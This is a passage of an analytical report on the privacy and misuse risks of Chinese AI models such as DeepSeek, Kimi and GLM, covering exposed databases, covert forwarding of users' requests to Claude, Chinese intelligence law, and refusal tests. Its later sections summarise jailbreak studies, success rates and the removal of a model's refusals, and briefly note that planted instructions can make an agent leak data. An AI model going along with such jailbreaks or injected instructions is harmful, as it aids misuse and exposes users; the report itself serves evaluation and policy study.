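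The privacy policy is the easiest thing to check, but it only covers what a company admits to doing or reserves the right to do. DeepSeek's policy once listed users' keyboard patterns and rhythms among the data it collected, which some people took to mean keylogging. The company later said it had never collected them in any country and had added the clause too early, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). However, DeepSeek told users too little about transfers of their data to other companies.

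To inspect the traffic, an assessor runs the app on a test phone and routes its connection through a computer that records each message. This shows what leaves the phone and which address it goes to, but not what happens to it afterwards. The address can also be misleading. NowSecure (2025), a firm that tests mobile apps, traced one of the DeepSeek app's connections to a cloud platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, but the address belonged to a machine in the United States on an American company's network.

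Taking the app's code apart can uncover functions that no test triggered, though a function's presence doesn't prove that it ever runs. An assessor can also scan the company's internet addresses for servers left open. This can reveal carelessness, but finding no open servers doesn't prove that the company is careful, since most of its systems are invisible from outside.

### What researchers found at DeepSeek

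DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores prompts and uploaded files on computers in China, according to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), which reprints a Reuters list of governments' actions. The app had about 130 million monthly users worldwide in December 2025, by a count cited in ZDNet Korea's *'AI 학습 거부권' 꺼낸 딥시크…한국 이용자 마음 돌릴까* (2026).

Wiz, a cloud-security company, found the worst exposure in January 2025 when it looked for DeepSeek systems that were open to the internet. It mapped about 30 of DeepSeek's web addresses. Two had unusual open ports that led to a database that required no password. Typing a simple command into a browser listed the database's tables. One table held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys that let software use DeepSeek's systems. According to Fortune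 (2025), the researchers found the database within minutes of starting.

Wiz suspects that an intruder could also have taken passwords and files from the server, but it says it only listed what was in the database and did not test this. It also couldn't establish whether anyone had copied the chats before DeepSeek closed the database. The exposure was an ordinary mistake in running a server, and it left the chats open to any government or criminal.

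NowSecure's test of the iPhone app in February 2025 found that the app sent some data over the internet without encryption, but it didn't show that this included people's prompts. In its summary, the firm describes the unencrypted data as "sensitive". The requests that it shows in detail contain the phone's language, its type and an identifier for the installation. NowSecure concedes that no single item of this kind is highly risky, although someone who collects enough of them can work out who a person is. In the firm's list of network addresses, those that carry the chats begin with "https", which means that the connection is encrypted.

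The app had security defects. Its developers had switched off an Apple protection that blocks unencrypted connections. In one place they used Triple DES, an outdated cipher, and wrote the key into the app, where anyone who took the app apart could read it. In the example NowSecure traced, this cipher protected only a user ID. The firm also recovered a username and password from a file on the phone. An attacker could do the same with physical access to the unlocked device.

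Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reported that experts saw "glaring security and privacy risks" in such design choices. That criticism of the design is fair, but NowSecure demonstrated less harm than the phrase suggests. NowSecure also has a commercial interest, because it sells app testing and its report recommends testing apps regularly.

The same month, the Canadian security company Feroot deciphered a deliberately obscured script on DeepSeek's web login page. The script contained links to login and identity systems run by China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the United States has barred from its market. Tau (2025) reports in *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company* that the Associated Press asked two academics to check this, and both confirmed the links.

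Neither Feroot nor the academics saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America. One of the academics, Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary, thought the code was probably active for some users or login methods. A harmless explanation would be that the code lets China Mobile confirm the phone numbers of its customers in China. Feroot's chief executive found it hard to believe that the code was there by accident. He may be right, but a login option for Chinese users would also be deliberate.

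### What the South Korean regulator could see

Unlike these researchers, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had documents from DeepSeek. It found that the company had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling them or getting their consent. One of the four was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, the ByteDance affiliate whose cloud platform NowSecure had noticed. According to The Express Tribune (2025), Volcano Engine received users' prompts and information about their devices, networks and apps.

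DeepSeek replied that Volcano Engine is a separate legal entity from ByteDance and that DeepSeek needed the transfers to improve its service and security. The commission answered that sending a user's entire prompt was not necessary for that. The transfers are the best-supported finding in this group, because DeepSeek disputed the reasons for them but did not deny making them.

DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025. It resumed them at the end of April after partly accepting the commission's recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The table gives the last reported position on each of the 2025 findings.

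| Finding | What DeepSeek did | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Storage in China | Narrowed its Korean policy in February 2026 | Storage in China continues |
| Open database | Closed it promptly after Wiz's warning | Fixed in January 2025 |
| Faults in the iPhone app | Fixed several security faults that foreign media had criticised, according to Korea JoongAng Daily | Partly fixed by April 2025, without a public list of which faults |
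| China Mobile code in the web login | Did not answer the Associated Press | Unresolved |
| Prompts sent to Volcano Engine | Stopped on 10 April 2025 | The commission told DeepSeek to delete what it had already sent |
| No way to refuse use of chats for training | Added an opt-out on 17 March 2025 | A switch in the settings, under the Korean policy of 2026 |

Anyone deciding in late 2026 whether to allow the app should have someone test the current version, because an app can change with every update. NowSecure recommends this for every mobile app.

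DeepSeek's Korean policy of February 2026 is stricter on paper than the April 2025 version, which provided for sending all the personal data that DeepSeek collected to China. According to ZDNet Korea, the new version limits this to prompts from which DeepSeek has removed identifying details. Removing those details is hard, because a prompt that asks for help with a CV or a divorce petition identifies people by its content.

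DeepSeek also changed how long it keeps data. It used to keep data until the user closed their account, and now keeps it until model training or optimisation is complete. ZDNet Korea interprets this as a move towards faster deletion. That interpretation is generous, because a company that is always improving its models could argue that training is never complete.

### Conversations that ended up with an American company

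The main finding of 2026 comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese company, secretly forwarded Kimi customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It also says that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and used them to train its own models.

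Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same more selectively. It says DeepSeek's servers checked incoming requests for text that would reveal another company's coding tool, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and forwarded some of those users' requests to Claude Opus. The report also accuses Xiaomi of feeding users' conversations into Claude.

The forwarded material included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. One Kimi user, who Anthropic believes is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu to ask whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Requests to DeepSeek exposed live credentials for a Russian government database, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

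A customer could not have discovered this by watching network traffic, because the request went to Moonshot's server as expected and was forwarded afterwards. Anthropic could see the forwarding only because it received the requests, so outsiders have to rely on its records and its judgment about who owned the accounts.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it admits it doesn't know whether Moonshot notified its customers. Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests for comment made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Chinese officials accused Anthropic of distorting the facts, according to unwire.hk's *中國 AI 被指一度由 Claude 代答 解放軍重要地點閉路電視 一度流入美國系統* (2026).

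The Chinese authorities nevertheless seem to have taken the matter seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) reported that the regulator had summoned all seven companies Anthropic named and had questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. When Stan wrote on 22 September, the investigation was still open, the regulator had not decided on any penalty, and her publication had not independently verified the report. The regulator would have had little reason to investigate if it thought Anthropic had made everything up, though an investigation doesn't prove the charge.

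In its own summary, Anthropic accuses only DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi of forwarding users' conversations, although Stan writes that it accused all seven companies of relaying customers' requests. Alibaba and Z.ai are among the seven because of alleged distillation. This doesn't show that the Qwen and Z.ai services are safe, and the tests of DeepSeek's app don't apply to them. Each company writes its own app and runs its own servers, so each needs to be tested separately.

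### From storage in China to access by the Chinese state

No study of DeepSeek has documented a Chinese official reading a foreign user's chats. Outside researchers couldn't observe this, because any handover of chats to officials would take place inside the company. People infer that officials could get the chats from where the data is stored and what Chinese law allows.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security bodies collect data to protect national security or investigate crime. The Cybersecurity Law obliges companies that run networks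 to give the police and state security bodies technical support.

People disagree about how far these duties go. On a narrow reading, "in accordance with law" limits them to requests that some other law authorises, and Article 35 requires a strict approval procedure. Article 7 states a general duty and does not mention servers or bulk access to foreigners' data. On a broad reading, these limits mean little in practice, because the state approves its own requests and companies cannot challenge them in an independent court. The duty of secrecy also means that the public would probably never hear of a request. Article 7 does not limit the duty to data stored in China, so moving the servers to Singapore would not settle the question if staff in Hangzhou could still log in to them.

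The broad reading is more convincing about what the state could do if it wanted a particular person's chats. That doesn't mean the state routinely collects everyone's. If Anthropic's account is right, a user connected to the Chinese military uploaded surveillance footage to Moonshot's Kimi, and the footage ended up with an American company. A government that closely monitored Moonshot's data would presumably have prevented that.

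China's Foreign Ministry responded to the South Korean findings by saying that the government has never asked companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never will. That response does not address the critics' point that a request for the data would be legal.

How much this risk matters depends on the user. The Chinese government has little reason to look up a Belgian student's essay plans, but it might well want an engineer's questions about a radar system. Several governments have kept DeepSeek off official devices for similar reasons. NowSecure gives the example of two people who ask the same question about nanoparticles. Data from their phones suggests that one is a student, while the other uses a network built for American emergency services. Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, told the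 Associated Press that what people type into DeepSeek is likely to matter more to national security than anything they do on TikTok.

### Which faults American services share

Much of what alarmed people about DeepSeek in early 2025 is normal in the industry. Black Dot Research's *Does the new Chinese DeepSeek AI contain spyware, malware or malicious code?*, a fact-check from Singapore, notes that ChatGPT and Meta's AI apps collect a similar amount of data. It also rates the claim that DeepSeek contains spyware as false, for lack of supporting evidence. That verdict goes too far, because it came from a web keyword search, which could find hidden code only if someone else had already found it.

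American services have leaked chats as well. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The same bug exposed some subscribers' payment details. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT that spring, and OpenAI satisfied the regulator within about a month. Nearly two years after blocking ChatGPT, the regulator blocked DeepSeek, saying the company had given too little information about its use of personal data. The Reuters list of January 2026 contains no mention of the DeepSeek block being lifted.

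The South Korean commission made the fairest comparison because it had already inspected six major AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to The Asia Business Daily. Nam Seok, who led the DeepSeek investigation, said that services like ChatGPT also transfer data abroad, but that DeepSeek had not told users or obtained their permission. The commission accepted that other companies also train on what users type, but objected that DeepSeek, unlike them, had offered no way to opt out. These were failures of compliance, and DeepSeek corrected several of them within weeks of the complaint.

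Anthropic's report also shows that an American provider can read what people send it. Its staff examined the forwarded conversations closely enough to describe the position of the cameras in Chengdu. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that if Anthropic or one of its competitors forwarded requests as Moonshot allegedly had, it "would be a large privacy scandal". He is probably right, and customers and regulators in the United States and Europe could take the company to court, whereas an American Kimi user has fewer options against Moonshot.

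Governments outside China can demand data too. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, let American agencies compel US companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A German who wanted to keep information from the US government therefore had reason to be careful with ChatGPT. The American system does include court oversight, although the court meets in secret, and companies have challenged orders and published counts of them. For an American defence contractor, however, which government would receive the data matters more than these safeguards.

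### Running the weights on one's own machine

All the findings in this section concern apps, servers and the companies that run them, so they don't apply to a user who downloads the weights and runs the model on their own hardware. The prompts stay on that hardware, so DeepSeek has nothing to store, leak, forward or hand over. In February 2025, NowSecure recommended running the model this way or using a version hosted by a company such as Microsoft. Customers who use a hosted version have to trust the host instead of DeepSeek.

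Some Western intermediaries, though, forward requests to other companies instead of running the model themselves. Anthropic found that many of the forwarded conversations came from users of routing services common in the United States and Europe. Such a service may send a request to a company that runs the model in Virginia or to the developer's own API in China, depending on price and availability. A customer who wants to keep data away from the developer has to check which hosts the router uses and exclude any that would pass data to the developer.

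Someone who runs the model is also responsible for securing it. If a hospital stores its doctors' prompts in a database without a password, it has the same fault that Wiz found. The weights need other software to run them, and that software can have security holes or send data back to its maker. Some downloads also include programs, which can do anything that other programs can. Watching the machine's network connections, as Hartford proposed, is a good check for these problems, and blocking the connections that it doesn't need is better.

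Running the model locally does not change its behaviour, and NowSecure warns that its built-in censorship remains. If an agent has access to email or the web, a planted instruction can still make it send data out.

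## Testing whether the model refuses dangerous requests

When someone runs a model locally, the only safeguard left against misuse is the tendency to refuse that the developer trained into it. Refusal is fairly easy to measure, because a tester needs little more than a list of requests and a way to score the answers. Many of the alarming percentages people quote about Chinese models come from such tests.

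### How a refusal test works

Testers begin with a set of harmful requests. CAISI used 30 in its cyber test of GLM-5.2, on subjects such as planning attacks, writing malicious code, sabotage and getting past common defences. Each request had a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Without such a purpose, a refusal would be hard to interpret, because many cyber tasks are dual-use, meaning that both attackers and defenders need to do them.

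The result depends heavily on what the testers consider harmful. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) took its categories of harm from a Chinese government standard for AI services, which treats politically forbidden content as a safety problem. A model could do well on such a test and still help someone build a weapon.

Testers usually run each request twice, first on its own and then with a jailbreak added. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the results for the one that worked best against each model. If a model refuses the plain request but complies when the jailbreak is added, its safeguards stop only people who don't try to get around them.

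Testers then grade the answers, usually with another AI model when there are many of them. The compliance rate is the share of requests that the tested model answered instead of refusing. CAISI counted only full compliance, so partial answers did not raise the rate.

The compliance rate counts a vague answer the same as working instructions, so CAISI scores detail separately. For each request, it has a list of keywords that a relevant answer would contain and measures the percentage that appear. Suppose model A complies with 60 of 100 requests and its answers contain a fifth of the keywords, while model B complies with 30 and its answers contain four-fifths. A complies twice as often, but B provides twice as much of the relevant detail overall (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, against 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). Neither score measures whether the answers are correct.

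Thirty requests is a small sample. If a model complies with 3 of 30, its true compliance rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%, at 95% confidence. That is enough to distinguish a model that nearly always refuses from one that nearly always complies, but not to rank two models that both mostly refuse.

A high refusal rate can also be a fault, because a model could get a perfect score by refusing every question that contains the word "virus", including those from doctors. Careful testers therefore add harmless requests that sound dangerous and count how many the model refuses.

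### The first tests of R1

Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and the networking company Cisco tested R1 soon after its release. Their attacks succeeded 100% of the time, according to TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*.

Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, published *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* in February 2025. In its tests, 45% of the attempts to get harmful content got past R1's safeguards, and 78% of the cybersecurity tests produced insecure or malicious code. The "11x" compares R1 with OpenAI's o1. If it refers to the same tests as the 45%, o1 failed about 4% of them.

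The academic paper *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports a similar weakness. DeepSeek's language models mostly refused direct harmful requests but were vulnerable to jailbreaks. Their safety also differed considerably between Chinese and English, so a test in one language is weak evidence of how safe a model is in the other.

Both that study and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found R1 less safe than V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. The further training that taught R1 to reason may have weakened some of V3's refusals, but neither study proves this.

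DeepSeek's own figures were nearly as bad as its critics'. In its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reported that R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the test requests when they were sent plainly and to 85.9% when a jailbreak was added. The jailbreak raised V3's rate from 17.6% to 36.4%.

Those figures are for the models without the "risk control system" that DeepSeek puts around its hosted service. With that system, R1 rejected roughly 80% or more of requests. According to the paper, open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen, have a more severe jailbreak problem than closed ones because people who run them locally don't have such a system.

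### Whether openness or a small budget explains the gap

In September 2025, CAISI tested R1-0528, the revised R1 and the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it examined. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. These differ slightly from NIST's figures, perhaps because they cover other DeepSeek models or break the requests down by type.

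Hartford, the developer who called CAISI's report a hit piece, thinks the gap comes from openness, because open models generally have fewer safety layers than proprietary ones. He also says gpt-oss is easy to jailbreak, but gives no data. If NIST's 8% is a plain average over all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused every one. Another jailbreak, perhaps one Hartford had in mind, might work much better on gpt-oss. But with the jailbreak used in this test, gpt-oss seems to have refused far more often than R1-0528, though both are open-weight.

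Some American open-weight models partly share R1's weakness to jailbreaks. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that jailbreaks that worked on R1 also got harmful answers from small versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. How well an American open-weight model is protected may therefore depend on who trained it.

Hartford also argues that R1 was easy to jailbreak because DeepSeek spent less on safety training, which he calls "a resource issue". This is plausible, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* likewise describes the results as unsurprising for a model without extensive safety training. Low spending would explain the failures without assuming that DeepSeek deliberately built a model to help criminals. The risk is the same for a company that puts the model in front of customers, though, and the small safety budget may be part of why the model was cheap.

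### DeepSeek V4-Pro

By May 2026, DeepSeek's newest model, V4-Pro, reliably refused plain requests. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent it requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it blocked all of them. The three researchers work at FAR.AI, a non-profit that looks for weaknesses in AI systems.

They then tried three attacks that required no expertise in machine learning. Success rates in every domain were between 98% and 100%. The slowest attack took them about two and a half hours. The fastest took about 15 minutes and used a jailbreak that someone had already shared on social media for an older model, V3.2. It worked on V4-Pro without changes.

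A buyer who had tested V4-Pro only with dangerous requests that didn't use a jailbreak would have given it a perfect score for refusing them. Jailbreaks sometimes make a model's answers worse, but V4-Pro's jailbroken answers were still useful, as far as Struppek and colleagues could measure. The model kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

A small budget is a less convincing explanation here. Training a model to withstand every possible jailbreak is expensive, and perhaps nobody knows how to do it, but checking a new model against a public jailbreak for the previous one costs almost nothing. DeepSeek may not consider such checks a priority, which would be negligent but wouldn't show that it wants people to misuse the model.

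Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own API, so the company could have filtered their requests. Either it didn't, or its filter let nearly all of them through. The rejection rates in DeepSeek's R1 paper are therefore no reason to think that V4-Pro's API blocks dangerous requests.

The study included no American model for comparison. FAR.AI has also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Both are closed American models, so their developers can repair them for every user at once, which DeepSeek can't do for copies of V4-Pro that people have already downloaded.

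### GLM-5.2 and requests that don't sound malicious

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better than DeepSeek's models at refusing overtly malicious requests. It refused most of CAISI's 30 cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective public jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. So developers can train a Chinese open-weight model to refuse such requests.

GLM-5.2 behaved differently when asked to do the same work without a stated criminal purpose. CAISI gave it 10 tasks that required building an exploit, and it never refused. By the calculation used earlier for Kimi K3's zero out of 41, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 26%, but even that wouldn't be much of an obstacle to a criminal.

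SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests, but CAISI and SaferAI asked for different things. GLM-5.2 apparently refuses requests that sound criminal but helps with the same kind of work when it could also be legitimate.

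People disagree about whether a model should refuse dual-use work. A security engineer may need an exploit to check that a flaw is serious, and Claude's refusals would have stopped that engineer as well as a thief. The company that hosts a closed model can let vetted defenders do more than other users. The developer of an open-weight model has to choose one level of refusal for everyone, and anyone who dislikes that choice can change it.

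In July 2026, Kimi K3's safeguards similarly did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Their report doesn't cover how K3 responds to overtly malicious requests or to any requests about biology or chemistry.

### GLM-5.3 and the removal of refusals

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers using simple techniques could bypass the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, which is the range newspapers quote. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

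The range combines three separate results. Two techniques that left the model unaltered worked 64% and 92% of the time, according to ITmedia's Japanese report *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The 100% result came from a copy of the model whose refusals Anthropic had deliberately weakened, so it would be wrong, as ITmedia points out, to say that attackers get past the released model's safeguards every time.

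The released GLM-5.3 refuses plainly worded dangerous requests about as often as Anthropic's models do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Like V4-Pro, it would pass a test that didn't include attacks on its safeguards.

Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of processor time to make the altered copy. This cost roughly $4,400, which fits the House chairmen's estimate of a few thousand dollars. On three public sets of harmful requests, the copy's refusal rates fell to about 3%, 2% and 12%, according to ITmedia. It did as well as the original on science tests and lost only a few per cent on some cyber tests. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, also reports that the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

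The comparison with Claude is partly unfair to Z.ai. Outsiders don't have Claude's weights and can't alter them, so no outside test of Claude corresponds to the 100%. But for anyone worried about misuse, preventing such alterations is an important advantage of closed weights. GPT-5 has the same advantage over gpt-oss, although OpenAI makes both.

The altered GLM-5.3 refused roughly 6% of requests, which shows why CAISI calls its refusal results for open-weight models a lower bound on misuse. Tom's Hardware notes that other people publish altered copies of open-weight models, so a criminal doesn't need to know how to alter one. The computing power needed to run a model as large as GLM-5.3 is still an obstacle, but it is less of one for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, whose refusal rate fell to 14%.

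Refusal tests of open-weight models are still worth running, even though a patient group with a server will get past a refusal. Most people use a model without modifying it, and many of those who might do harm are impulsive, unskilled or young. A refusal may be enough to stop a teenager who asks how to poison a classmate.

The table gives the main results. Each tester used its own requests, attacks and grading, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models.

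| Test | Model and set-up | Asked plainly | Under attack | American models under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) | R1 without the hosted filter | 25.2% unsafe answers | 85.9% unsafe answers | – |
| NIST, September 2025 | R1-0528 on CAISI's servers | – | 94% compliance | 8% compliance |
| Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | V4-Pro through DeepSeek's API | 0% compliance | 98–100% success | Not tested |
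| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on CAISI's servers, malicious cyber requests | Refused most | Refused most | – |
| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Refused about as often as Claude | 64% and 92% success, 100% with an altered copy | No success against Claude |

### Why an answer about a weapon is not yet a weapon

Enkrypt AI's report on R1 says the model explained in detail how sulphur mustard, the poison in mustard gas, reacts with DNA, and calls this "a clear biosecurity threat". Toxicology textbooks explain the same reaction, and some early chemotherapy drugs work in a closely related way. The model's explanation doesn't cover how to obtain the ingredients, make the poison safely or spread it, but it would still count as a failure in a compliance test.

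Practical skill matters a lot, especially in biology. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. It did make sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and killed people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A group that can't make biological weapons may still be able to make chemical ones, though a biological weapon that spreads from person to person could kill far more people.

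A simple calculation shows where refusal tests fit in. Let *c* be the chance that a person gets a real answer from the model, *s*₁ the chance that the person succeeds with that answer, and *s*₀ the chance of success with only the internet and a library. The model then adds

*c* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

to the person's chance of success. Refusal tests measure *c*. Suppose that an answer would raise the chance of success from 1% to 3%. A model that complies with 94% of requests would add 1.9 percentage points and a model that complies with 8% would add 0.16. If the answer doesn't help at all, both models add nothing, although their compliance rates are as far apart as before. And if a determined person removes an open-weight model's refusals, *c* is close to 1 whatever the developer did, so the added risk depends almost entirely on how much the answers help.

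*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to test for misuse: automated question sets, attempts by experts to get dangerous help, and trials in which people try a task with or without a model. One question set, the VCT, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Question sets are cheap and easy to repeat, but they don't show what happens when a person tries something, fails and asks again.

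### What is known about biology and chemistry

The Chinese models know a good deal of science. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and V4-Pro 73.5% on olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the gaps could be mostly chance. The Next Web reports that SaferAI puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks.

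UK AISI has a private set of biology questions covering general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with a doctorate in biology score 40 to 50% on average, and a model first scored higher than that in 2024, according to UK AISI's *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report isn't about Chinese models, but CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 would probably beat those biologists too. A high score on a written test wouldn't show that the model can help a beginner with practical work, such as keeping cells alive.

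GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. As with the cyber requests, public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI did not report testing chemical requests, but FAR.AI's test of V4-Pro included chemical weapons and found the near-total success rates described above.

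The broadest comparison comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. In the third quarter of 2025 it assessed models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and summarised the results in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. The models did somewhat better on chemistry, where 30% refused more than 80% of the questions and 25% refused fewer than 40%.

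Weak biological safeguards were therefore common in the industry at the time. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 across Concordia AI's jailbreak tests. Concordia AI also gives each model a risk index based on both its abilities and its safeguards. The index for biology and chemistry rose sharply and then fell for the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families, while the biology index rose steeply for Hunyuan, the Chinese company Tencent's family of models. Treating "Chinese models" as one group would hide this difference. Concordia AI's low marks for many models are also hard to dismiss as American hostility.

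Some developers outside China also lack published tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) graded seven companies and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism. The other four were DeepSeek, Zhipu, Meta and xAI.

A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba an F for risk assessment. The French company Mistral also got an F. The best grade was a C+, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These grades are for the companies' efforts to assess risk, so a company with an F may still have a harmless model.

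*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) is an independent evaluation with a wider scope than the official one. It examined jailbreaks, excessive refusals, dual-use knowledge and other behaviour such as honesty. It tested K3 through Moonshot's own service, with Moonshot's filter active, and through another host that ran the official weights without a filter. For comparison, it also tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

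Comparing the filtered and unfiltered versions of K3 is useful because customers choose between them. But Agarwal left K3's reasoning on in the filtered version and turned it off in the unfiltered one, so the filter or the reasoning could be responsible for any difference in behavior. The audit has one author, and a second group should repeat it before anyone relies on it as much as they might on a joint government test.

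### The trial that measured what people can do

Hong and colleagues published the most direct evidence on biological misuse in February 2026. In their randomised trial, beginners worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. The main set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group.

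The trial estimated *s*₁ − *s*₀ in the calculation above at −1.4 percentage points. With 153 participants, that is a difference of about one person, and nearly everyone in both groups failed, so the result isn't good evidence that AI made people worse at biology. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, by margins that could be due to chance. The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 turned beginners into competent virologists. It was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and it didn't test people who already had laboratory training.

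The models have also improved since Hong and colleagues ran their trial, which predates V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026, Chinese or American. Such a trial could give one group an open-weight model with its refusals removed, another a closed model with its safeguards on, and another only the internet. If the open-weight group did no better than the internet-only group, the high compliance rates would matter much less for biological weapons. If it did much better, even a perfect score on a refusal test would offer little reassurance once a model's weights were public.

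## Measuring how well the model can attack computer systems

Attacks on computers are easier to study than biological misuse. Responsible testers won't let a model help make a real pathogen, so they rely on written answers and stand-in tasks. To test computer attacks, they can give the model a copy of real software with a real flaw, keep both on an isolated machine and see whether the attack works. Governments and companies have done this repeatedly with Chinese models, and the results are the strongest evidence about any of the models' dangerous abilities.

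The results are also easy to misread without some knowledge of the tests. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's tests put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly level with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to trusted defenders in April because it could build exploits on its own. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, which doesn't conflict with Anthropic's finding.

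### Milestones on the way to an exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures in depth how well a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine into a working exploit. Many other benchmarks count an attack as a success once the software crashes. Lee and Brumley argue that this hides the hard part, because someone who can crash a browser engine is still a long way from running their own code on it. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who runs their own code using any one of the benchmark's 41 flaws.

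Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 milestones on five levels. At the lowest level, the model's code reaches the faulty part of V8. It then has to make the flawed version misbehave where the repaired version does not, gain limited control of memory inside V8's protective barrier, get past that barrier, and finally take control of the program. The last milestone is code execution, meaning the attacker can run any code they choose. An automatic grader runs each submission and checks what it did, using secret values that change every time so that a model can't pass by falsely reporting success.

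The model starts with a description of the flaw and the patch that repaired it. A high score therefore shows that a model can exploit known flaws, not that it can find new ones. Exploiting known flaws is still a practical danger, because attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, and many people install patches late.

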